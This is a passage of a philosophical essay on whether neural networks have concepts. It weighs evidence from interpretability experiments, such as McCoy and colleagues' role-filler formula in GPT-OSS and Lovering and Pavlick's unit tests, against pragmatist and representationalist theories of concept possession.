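The "mover" heads in GPT-2, which copied names in one task and colours in another, are a better example of a general step. Their reuse, unlike the reuse of a single feature, is evidence about how general the network's operations are. Shea cites similar components in other transformers, including some that attend to whichever word is the object of a sentence.

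The format of a representation and the type of computation performed on it can vary independently. "Fido is a dog" has a subject and a predicate, yet the step from it to "Fido barks" is content-specific. Some game-playing networks store each screen as a vector and compare a new screen with every stored one using the same similarity formula. That step is general, even though the vectors have no sentence-like structure. Shea's distinction applies to steps between representations. At a lower level, every network multiplies and adds numbers in the same way for all inputs, but this alone doesn't make its reasoning general.

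To test one general pattern of inference, Mody and Carey showed children two pairs of cups, A and B, and C and D, and hid a sticker in each pair. They then showed that A was empty. A child who represents "A or B" and "C or D" can conclude that B has a sticker. A child who only keeps a list of possible places can cross off A, but has no reason to prefer B to C or D. Children passed from about age three, and so did a grey parrot called Griffin.

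On Quilty-Dunn's interpretation, younger children already have records in the right format but can't yet reason with them. A rival explanation is that the children who pass update probabilities. Once A is empty, the chance of a sticker is 1 for B but only a half each for C and D. A network could pass in either way, so researchers would also have to look at how it reached its answer.

### Conjunctions in image models

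In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick turned Jerry Fodor's criteria for concepts into tests for image models. They drew simple images in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal row of smooth-edged ovals. They tested five networks, three of them already trained on large collections of images.

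The networks mostly passed three of the four tests:

- **Grounding.** Changing the shape, layout or edge changed the label as it should, with about 98% accuracy. When 99% of the training images in each class had the same colour, the pretrained models were still right about 75% of the time on images where colour was no longer a guide. Chance was 5.6%.
- **Reusability.** A probe that had learned to detect a vertical layout in some classes could also detect it in classes it had never seen. Accuracy was about 75% if the probe had learned each layout from only one class, and higher if it had learned from many.
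- **Modularity.** Removing the information about layout from the activations largely left shape and edge detectable.

All five failed the causal test. After the researchers removed the layout information that the probe used, the system could still distinguish classes that differed only in layout. It therefore seems to have labelled the images using information other than what the probe had found. The networks may have represented "horizontal oval" as a single unit in addition to its parts. Or the removal may have been incomplete, since it deleted only the most prominent linear direction for each property. Repeating the removal also damaged the information about everything else.

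Even a perfect score would not have shown that the representations have a sentence-like format. A dax is oval *and* horizontal *and* smooth, and the order of these properties makes no difference, so a plain sum of three vectors could pass every test. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that their tests don't cover cases where the order of the arguments matters.

### Replacing activations with a formula

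McCoy and colleagues tested such cases. They first guessed which fillers and roles an input contains, then fitted a vector to each filler and role, along with W and b, so that the formula came as close as possible to the network's activations. They then replaced the activations with the formula's output and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer.

The first experiments used small networks that reversed lists of letters. When the formula's roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, the networks were right at least 99.98% of the time in all ten training runs. When every letter had the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, the formula was a poor substitute. But the plain sum worked well for networks that sorted letters into alphabetical order. The original order makes no difference to that task, so the networks apparently didn't need to encode it.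 A model's format for one task may therefore be a poor guide to its format for another.

In seven large language models, McCoy and colleagues studied the activation at the full stop after sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". With roles for subject, verb and object, the formula preserved everything needed to reconstruct these sentences. For more complex sentences, each word's position counted from both ends of the sentence worked better than its grammatical role, which suggests that the activation mainly encodes word order. The results show what information the activations contain, but a separate network did the reconstructing, so the language models may not use that information.

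A larger experiment on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fills that gap. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code and three kinds of sentence rewriting. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's activations for the varying part of the input at every layer, then let the model answer. With roles suited to each task, average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the unmodified model's.

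They also edited single roles. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added its vector for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". This edit closely resembles the test with the dog and the man, because the filler stays the same while its role changes, and the model's behavior changes accordingly. Across 31 types of edit, some to fillers and some to roles, the average success rate was 90.3%.

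The edits could still have worked if the model had an unrelated vector for every pair of word and role. To rule this out, the researchers left certain pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, they might have included "scientist" in other roles but never as a subject. If pairs were unrelated, the formula would place the missing words correctly only by chance, or about one time in six for three words. It did much better than that for almost all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. Its success is good evidence of role-filler independence, at least of the recoverable kind.

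The researchers withheld those pairs from the formula but not from the networks, which may have been trained on them often. The results therefore show that the networks' codes are systematic, but not that the networks could handle combinations absent from their training data. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often do badly at this. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

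The structure is also only approximate. The reconstructing network was right 71% of the time when given GPT-OSS's real middle-layer activations at the full stop after complex sentences, and 96% of the time when given the formula's cleaner version of them. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks like GPT-OSS come close to being symbol systems but are not fully symbolic.

### Recombination across roles and relations

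Of the three kinds of redeployment, recombination is the most informative about format, because only it tests what happens to a part when its neighbours change. We would expect convergence from a sentence-like code, a plain sum or an efficient switchboard, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Multiple use shows that several processes can use a feature, but each may apply its own list of facts.

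Some forms of recombination are weak evidence of a sentence-like format. The layouts and shapes in Lovering and Pavlick's images recombined freely, but adding a layout representation to a shape representation would allow that. The markers on a map also recombine, since any town can go in any position. A sentence-like format makes the more demanding prediction that the same representation can keep its identity as it moves from one role to another, in many different relations.

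The edits to GPT-OSS are strong evidence for the change of role. They are much weaker evidence for the range of relations, because McCoy and colleagues fitted a new formula for each task, with roles they chose for that task, such as "adjective describing the object" for grammar and "second letter in the list called x" for code. The model could have a separate encoding for each kind of problem, each as specialised as a map. A better test would fit one set of fillers and one way of binding them, then check whether the vector for "spy" learned from sentences about helping still works when the word appears in a syllogism or a list.

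## Whether redeployability is evidence of concepts or part of what they are

Suppose a researcher ran that test, and the vector for "spy" worked equally well in sentences, syllogisms and lists. Philosophers would still disagree about what she had found. Some would say she had found a concept, because a concept is just a representation that a thinker can use this widely. Others would say she had found good evidence of a certain type of internal symbol, and that this symbol would be a concept even in a network that could do much less with it.

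### Four claims about redeployability

Someone who says that redeployability makes a feature concept-like could mean any of these:

- Redeployability is evidence that a representation has a conceptual format.
- Redeployability is necessary, so a representation without it isn't a concept.
- Redeployability is sufficient, so any representation with it is a concept.
- Redeployability is what having a concept consists in.

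Redeployability could be fallible evidence of a concept, just as a cough is evidence of flu although other illnesses cause coughs and some people with flu don't cough. The claim that having a concept consists in redeployability is stronger even than the claim that redeployability is necessary and sufficient for having one. A number is two if and only if it is an even prime, but being two doesn't consist in being an even prime. Similarly, all concepts and only concepts might be redeployable simply because symbols of the right type always have that capacity.

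The same experiment can have different implications for the two claims. For example, swapping France for China in Claude changed its answers to several questions at once, but swapping one number word for another did not.

| Claim about redeployability | If one swap changes many answers | If the swap changes none |
|---|---|---|
| It is evidence | A conceptual format is more likely | A conceptual format is less likely |
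| It is necessary | The feature may be a concept | The feature isn't a concept |
| It is sufficient | The feature is a concept | The feature may still be a concept |
| It is what having a concept consists in | The feature is a concept, and no fact about format could change that | The feature isn't a concept, whatever its format |

The table is based on the results taken at face value, but a failed swap may only mean that the researchers' lens missed the right direction. Anyone who thinks redeployability is necessary for having concepts is especially at risk of mistaking a gap in the method for the lack of a concept. The table also equates redeployability with multiple use, which even a hotel's fire alarm has. Minimalists, who think redeployability is sufficient, mean recombination among cognitive abilities.

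Interpretability researchers often don't say which of the four claims they accept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts the presence of some concept and is causally relevant to it. Such a feature might correspond to one of our concepts without being one of the model's. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) sets a higher standard, saying that researchers should show that features also play the functional role that concepts play in people before claiming to have found human concepts in a model.

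### The case for concept pragmatism

Concept pragmatists hold that to have a concept is to have certain abilities. Jerry Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), attributes this view to most of the important philosophers of mind and language of the twentieth century, and rejects it. In the basic version, someone has the concept of a tree if they can tell good examples of trees from other things and accept some of the inferences that thoughts about trees support, such as that anyone who swallowed a tree swallowed a plant. Camp's theory is a pragmatist theory that instead emphasises recombination and independence from stimuli.

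The best argument for pragmatism starts from the fact that nobody observes a concept directly. Psychologists posit concepts to explain what people and animals can do. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg asked a parrot named Alex whether objects were the same or different in colour, shape, number or kind, and some of the objects and colours were new to the tests. According to Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels concluded from this work that to have the concept of one colour, an animal also needs a concept of a contrasting colour and at least two concepts of another sort, such as two shapes, that it can combine with the colours.

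An animal that only reacted to red things could not report that a red square and a red triangle match in colour but differ in shape. If an animal could report this and give many similar answers, separate representations of colour and shape would explain how, which is a good reason to posit them. There would be no such reason if the animal had none of these abilities. The pragmatist therefore includes the abilities in the definition, so that a representation counts as a concept only if it provides the abilities that justified positing concepts.

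In *Putting Concepts to Work* (2004), Prinz and Clark add an argument from evolution. Brains exist to guide bodies through a complicated world, and Prinz and Clark think the contents of thoughts depend importantly on the actions those thoughts support. A similar argument applies to networks, because training adjusts internal states according to their effects on the output. Beckmann and Queloz say language models fit the American pragmatists' view of concepts perfectly in this respect, quoting John Dewey's phrase "differential testing by consequences".

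Some researchers already apply an ability-based account to networks. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses an image classifier that developed an aeroplane detector while learning to recognise airfields and hangars. Räz treats a feature that helps identify several classes as evidence that the network has learned inferential relations, such as the one between hangars and aeroplanes. On his account, representing such relations is part of having a concept's meaning. He also warns that the detector might respond to shiny tubes with horizontal bars where a person sees aeroplanes, so it isn't certain which concept the relations involve.

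In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) go further and argue that meaning itself arises from conceptual role, or how internal states relate to one another. For example, "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although there are no such machines to refer to. If they are right, a feature's uses help determine what it represents and are not just evidence of it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) question whether the statistical relations a model learns are inferential roles or only resemble them.

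Pragmatists can also treat behavioural tests as fairly direct evidence of a concept. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were sensitive to both the wording and the purpose of a rule, regardless of reasoning effort. For a pragmatist, the ability to apply rules in this way is at least part of having the concept of a rule. A representationalist would say that this ability still needs an explanation.

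### The charge of circularity

Fodor's alternative, which he calls Cartesianism, is that to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs as such. The words "as such" matter because someone might think about Granny's favourite animals without realising that they are dogs. It fits naturally with representationalism about concepts, the view that concepts are internal symbols.

Quilty-Dunn explains why representationalists think pragmatism is circular. Abilities such as drawing inferences depend on mental processes, and those processes are operations on representations. If having the representations consisted in having the abilities, each would depend on the other. In his view, abilities can be excellent evidence of concepts, but pragmatists mistake this evidence for what a concept is.

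Fodor raises a similar objection about sorting. Someone who can separate triangles from everything else might be counting angles or counting sides. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so even infinitely many examples couldn't show which concept the person was using. To count as using the concept of a triangle, the person must sort the figures *as triangles*, which requires already having the concept.

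Fodor's example for inference is the concept of conjunction. Suppose someone accepts "John and Mary swim" exactly when they accept that John swims and that Mary swims. They might do so by reflex or because of a rare disease. Their behaviour shows that they have the concept only if they accept the sentence because they understand it, and understanding it requires the concept.

Rey (2004) replies in *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* that a functional definition easily avoids this circle. For example, a machine might add P and Q to its memory whenever the memory contains "P & Q", and add "P & Q" whenever it contains both. An engineer can define "&" by these steps without first assuming that the machine understands "and". Rey also argues that Fodor's theory of content is open to his own objection about sorting. The theory links a symbol's content to what the symbol covaries with, and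 anything that covaries with triangles also covaries with closed three-sided figures.

Pragmatists can also avoid circularity by separating what explains an ability from what puts a state in a category. A muscle's contractions explain how blood circulates, and the muscle is a heart because its function is to pump blood. Similarly, a pragmatist can say that a direction and the weights that read it explain how Claude answers several questions about France, and that the direction is a concept because it supports so many uses. But it is circular to identify the concept with the ability and then cite the concept to explain the ability, just as it is circular to explain why opium makes people sleepy by citing its power to make people sleepy.

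Pragmatists and supporters of the mental representation view both appeal to explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supporters of the mental representation view cite, for example, the need to explain how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts. Both sides posit concepts to explain abilities, but they disagree about whether a concept can exist without the abilities it normally explains.

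Fodor also argues that recognition abilities don't combine as concepts do. He invents a bird, the night-flying bluebird. Daylight is best for recognising blue things and night is best for recognising things that fly at night, so someone good at both might still be unable to spot the bird. Yet anyone with the concepts of being blue, being a bird and flying at night can think about a night-flying bluebird. This is a good argument against the view that having a concept consists in convergence, since convergence is close to an ability to recognise. It is much weaker against Camp, who makes combining representations part of the ability.

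### A creature with too little memory

Quilty-Dunn imagines a creature that uses a concept to identify things it perceives. It has too little working memory to keep the concept active after the thing has gone, so it can't think about absent things, combine the concept freely, or draw inferences with it. A chip that added working memory would let it do all of this. Quilty-Dunn argues that the creature could have had the concept before the chip was inserted. The chip adds no information about what the concept is about, so it is hard to see how it could have supplied the concept.

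He points out that Camp already accepts part of this reasoning, since she grants that a trauma or a strange chemical reaction could stop a person from recombining their concepts without destroying the underlying abilities. If an injury can block the use of a concept without removing it, the normal design of a species' brain might do the same.

Quilty-Dunn then concludes that Fodor himself makes concepts depend too much on abilities. To think about dogs, a creature has to retrieve a symbol from memory, and retrieval can fail. People at a pub quiz often know an answer but can't recall it until someone says it. A species might even have inherited symbols that its ancestors used but no living member can retrieve. On his view, which he calls possession-as-storage, to have a concept is just to store a certain symbol in memory. Colin McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, reaches a similar conclusion.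 He argues that a concept is the basis of an ability to think about something, not the ability itself, much as legs are still legs when they are paralysed.

A straightforward pragmatist has to say that the creature acquired the concept when it received the chip. This isn't absurd, because things can change category without changing internally, as a banknote does when a central bank issues it and it becomes money. But a severe headache can stop someone from thinking about dogs, and a pragmatist won't want to say that the person loses the concept for an afternoon. They can compare the person to a pianist without a piano, who still knows how to play. They then need to explain why a lifelong obstacle should matter more than a temporary one.

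Quilty-Dunn considers a modified pragmatism on which a creature has a concept if it has a state that *could* be used in free recombination and inference, given the right circumstances and mental architecture. The creature meets this condition before it receives the chip. He thinks even a follower of Fodor could accept this view, but that it loses pragmatism's main attraction, the link between concepts and tasks a creature can actually perform.

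The modified view also needs a limit on what counts as the right circumstances. McGinn imagines someone who lacks a concept but can press a button to have it installed in less than a second. This person could soon think about the subject, but doesn't have the concept yet. Unlike the chip, which would help with any subject, the button supplies something specific to one subject. If the right circumstances could include such specific additions, almost any state would qualify, even raw signals from the retina, because an engineer could add a decoder that let them feed into inferences.

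The view that having a concept means storing a symbol has a different problem. If a creature inherits a symbol but cannot retrieve it, it is unclear what would make that symbol represent dogs. Most naturalistic theories of content, as Millière and Buckner describe them, require a representation both to carry information about what it represents and to guide what the creature does, and this symbol now does neither. It might still represent dogs because of what it did for the creature's ancestors.

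The format of an unused symbol is harder to explain. Quilty-Dunn distinguishes concepts from pictures by their format, and he follows Camp in holding that a sentence-like format requires a functional relation between a representation's parts. How parts function depends on the processes that use them. The same computer file can be a picture for one program and a string of meaningless characters for another. Quilty-Dunn could answer that the unused symbol gets its format from the way the creature's processes handle other symbols of the same type. But then having a concept would depend on the creature's abilities after all, though not on what it can do with that particular concept.

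### A feature with one connection left

The next two cases are thought experiments about networks. In the first, a dog feature has thirty connections to later operations, which give the sound a dog makes, its number of legs, the name for its young and so on. An engineer cuts every connection except the one that leads to "woof". The feature still responds to "dog", "Hund" and photos of dogs exactly as before.

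A pragmatist would say that the network has lost its concept of a dog, or most of it, and now has only a dog detector linked to a sound. One problem with this view is that there is no obvious point at which the concept disappears. Fodor also argues that if every use helps to determine which concept a person has, then two people with slightly different beliefs about dogs never share a concept. If only some uses do, pragmatists need a principle for choosing them, and Fodor doubts that anyone has one.

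But a pragmatist can separate whether a feature is a concept from which concept it is. Having a wide enough range of uses, none of them essential, could make a feature a concept, while what it responds to could make it, for example, the concept of a dog. Fodor's dilemma is much less serious for this position. The boundary between concepts and other features would still be vague, but it could be useful anyway.

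On possession-as-storage, the network keeps its concept of a dog after the cuts if the feature was the right type of symbol before them. An atomist about concepts would agree that the cuts don't change which concept it is. *atomism pluralism and conceptual content* (2020) defines atomism as the view that a concept's identity doesn't depend even partly on its relations to other concepts.

To test this verdict, suppose a second network only ever learned to output "woof" in response to dogs and, by coincidence, has exactly the same weights as the damaged one. If both networks have the concept, a very simple detector can have it. If only the damaged one does, the difference lies entirely in its history, and a researcher could not find it by examining every weight and activation.

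A modified pragmatist might say that the damaged network keeps the concept because an engineer could restore the connections. But those connections are specific to dogs, so restoring them is more like pressing McGinn's button than inserting the memory chip. In a transformer, a later layer with suitable weights could read any direction in the residual stream, so if such repairs counted, every direction that tracks something would be a concept.

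The chip is more like a general aid that leaves the weights unchanged, such as letting a model write out its reasoning. When researchers removed much of Claude's J-space content, letting it write out its reasoning partly made up for the loss. If a model could use a feature in inference only when allowed to write, a modified pragmatist would have some reason to say that it had the concept all along.

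A real network might also still answer questions about dogs after the cuts, by other means. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a feature may be only one of many internal representations of the same concept. A pragmatist could then say that the network still has a concept of a dog but that this feature no longer provides it.

### A network that memorises every use

In the other thought experiment, a network has features for 100 people and 50 properties, and has learned a separate response to each of the 5,000 pairings. A second network has the same 150 features but combines them with a single general procedure. Both networks answer every question about these pairings correctly. If a researcher replaces Ann's feature with Bob's, both answer as they should for Bob.

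The difference appears when an engineer gives each network a feature for a new person, Cara. The network with the general procedure can immediately pair Cara with all 50 properties, while the memorising network must first learn 50 more responses.

Ned Block's "Blockhead" is a more extreme case than the memorising network. Millière and Buckner describe it as a machine that converses by looking up each input in a giant database of possible exchanges. They deny that language models are literally Blockheads, since the models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. The memorising network is a harder case because it has shared features. It has multiple use, as well as convergence if words and pictures activate the same features, and lacks only a general way to use those features.

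Pragmatists disagree about whether this network has the concepts. If only the range of correct answers matters, it does, but so would a large enough lookup table with no shared parts. If the ability must extend to new cases, the network doesn't have them, and pragmatists need to say how new the cases must be. In a discussion that Boge cites, Andy Clark required a system to adapt an old skill to a new *kind* of problem, which is a much higher standard than coping with Cara.

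The pragmatist should deny that the memorising network has the concepts. Evans thought that a person uses the same ability in every thought about Ann, but this network has a separate ability for each property it can pair with her. A pragmatist who defines concepts by how a thinker's abilities are structured, rather than by which tasks the thinker gets right, can exclude the network without requiring it to handle every strange combination.

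On possession-as-storage, it doesn't matter how the network learned to use its features. If the features have the right format, they are concepts, and the network merely lacks a general process for using them, as Quilty-Dunn thinks two-year-olds do. But if the network has learned each response separately, its answers are no evidence that it combines its features like words. A representationalist would have to find that structure in the activations, for example with the method McCoy and colleagues used.

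If redeployability is only evidence of concepts, that evidence may be misleading in the case of the memorising network. Someone who thinks concepts consist in redeployability must either exclude the network by definition or accept that it has concepts.

### Shea's several definitions

Nicholas Shea doesn't think there has to be one correct definition of "concept", but his own account of human concepts is demanding. In *Concepts as plug & play devices*, Shea (2022) argues that a human concept can both combine with other concepts to form a thought and run simulations in specialised systems, such as those for movement, vision and space. In one series of experiments he cites, people who reasoned about when water would spill from a tilted glass usually got the wrong answer, but people who imagined tilting the glass got it right.

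His model for this is the rat's place cells. While the rat compares routes, its brain disconnects these cells from what the rat is sensing and doing, then reconnects them to guide its movements. Human concepts also work with such specialised systems, but can combine with one another much more generally.

In *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on Shea's later book *Concepts at the Interface*, Fisher illustrates the two roles with the concept of lavender. Someone can infer from "lavender is a purple plant" that some plants are purple, and the same concept gives them access to knowledge from experience. In his reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea reports Fisher's points that language models don't seem to have representations of sensation and movement or a map of space, and that it is unclear whether they represent things as good or bad. This raises the question of whether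 a model that can't run simulations using such representations could have concepts at all.

Shea replies that "concept" is a theoretical term that researchers can define in different ways. A demanding definition could require working memory, control of attention, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and a shared space in which different systems jointly represent a situation. A less demanding one might require only general-purpose combination, and would apply to young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. But a system that met only the less demanding definition would lack much of the power of human thought. Shea also allows that a model which has learned how colours resemble one another might already have a specialised system for simulating them.

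His position also complicates the four claims. In the 2022 article, he made recombination part of the definition by stipulating that only recombinable parts of conscious, deliberate thought count as concepts. In the reply to Fisher, he explains that his book instead starts by pointing to examples, the representations people use in deliberation. If researchers then discovered that these representations don't recombine freely, they would have been wrong about concepts but wouldn't have to conclude that people have none. Recombination could therefore be a very important property that researchers discovered in human concepts, without being part of the definition.

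Because of this flexibility, when a researcher reports concepts in the narrow sense, a reader may assume that they meet every requirement of the demanding one. Some philosophers avoid this problem by dropping the word "concept" from psychology. *Theoretical indispensability of concepts* (2020) replies that psychologists need the general term to group different kinds of representation. Even Edouard Machery's definition, which refers to "higher" cognitive capacities, seems to rely on the term, because the obvious way to pick out those capacities is to say that they involve concepts.

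### Boge's functional concept proxies

Boge proposes the term "functional concept proxy", instead of "concept", for what networks have. A functional concept proxy is a part of a system that plays the same causal role as a concept in one set of tasks but fails to do so in at least one task outside that set. Similarly, a colleague who votes on your behalf at a meeting replaces you in that decision but not in the rest of your job.

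The idea fits both thought experiments. The damaged dog feature is a proxy for the concept of a dog when the task is to name the sound dogs make. The memorising network's features are proxies for concepts across the 5,000 familiar pairings, but they fail when Cara is introduced. Researchers can also use Boge's description to decide where to look next, since they can detect a proxy by changing the tasks.

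But the standard for being a proxy is low. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye would presumably have a proxy for the concept of a person, although one put there by its designers. He finds deep networks interesting because they develop proxies on their own.

Boge's reasons for denying that networks have real concepts are less convincing. One is that there is little evidence that networks are conscious, but he acknowledges that some representations may not require consciousness. Another is that people can keep enriching a concept. For example, a biology student may start with almost no idea what epigenetics is and gradually connect it to many other subjects. Boge doubts that a network trained to minimise one predefined measure of error can develop concepts this flexible.

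Millière and Buckner call a similar inference the "redescription fallacy". A model's training objective doesn't fully describe what the model learns to do, and developers usually train chatbots further after they have learned to predict text. Whether a particular feature can acquire new connections should be tested, not inferred from the objective. The student is also a problem for Boge's distinction, because at the start of the course they would fail most tasks that involve epigenetics. If they still have a basic concept of it, failing some tasks can't be enough to make a representation a mere proxy. The important difference would be whether the representation can grow. Boge expected the claim that networks have concepts to become easier to defend as networks began to take in more than one kind of input, as many now do.

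### Is the disagreement only about words?

Some of the disagreement is about how to use the word "concept". A pragmatist and a representationalist can agree about everything that activates the damaged dog feature, everything that uses it and everything that would happen if an engineer restored its connections. They would then expect the same results from every experiment on the network. If they still disagree about whether the feature is a concept, they could follow Shea's advice, say which properties they mean and drop the dispute.

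Other parts of the disagreement lead to different expectations. Quilty-Dunn thinks that conceptual abilities grow out of representations that already have a conceptual format, so he expects to find cases where the format exists before the abilities, and where the representations serve as premises once a creature can reason. Researchers could look for the same sequence in a network by saving copies of it during training. They would check whether each copy's code for a word stays the same when the word changes roles, and whether the copy can draw new inferences from sentences that use the word in those roles.

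If the format regularly appeared first and predicted which inferences the network would soon learn, that would support Quilty-Dunn's account of where these abilities come from. If format and inference always developed together, subject by subject, his account would lose support as a description of networks. A pragmatist could accept either result, but would have more reason to define concepts by their uses if the format explained nothing until the uses appeared.

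The two sides also expect different things from a general aid, such as extra memory or space to write. If a model already stores suitable symbols and lacks only the means to use them, one aid should improve its reasoning about many subjects, including those on which nobody has trained it to use the aid. If it has learned each use separately, the aid should help with some subjects and not others. A representationalist who blames failures on limited memory has to predict broad improvement, but a pragmatist needn't predict uneven improvement.

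That prediction matters because, as Millière and Buckner point out, a system may have a competence and still fail a test for unrelated reasons, such as the other demands of the task. So when a model fails, a representationalist can often say that it has the concept but can't use it. To make that claim testable, they have to name the obstacle, remove it without teaching the model anything about the subject, and see whether the model then succeeds.
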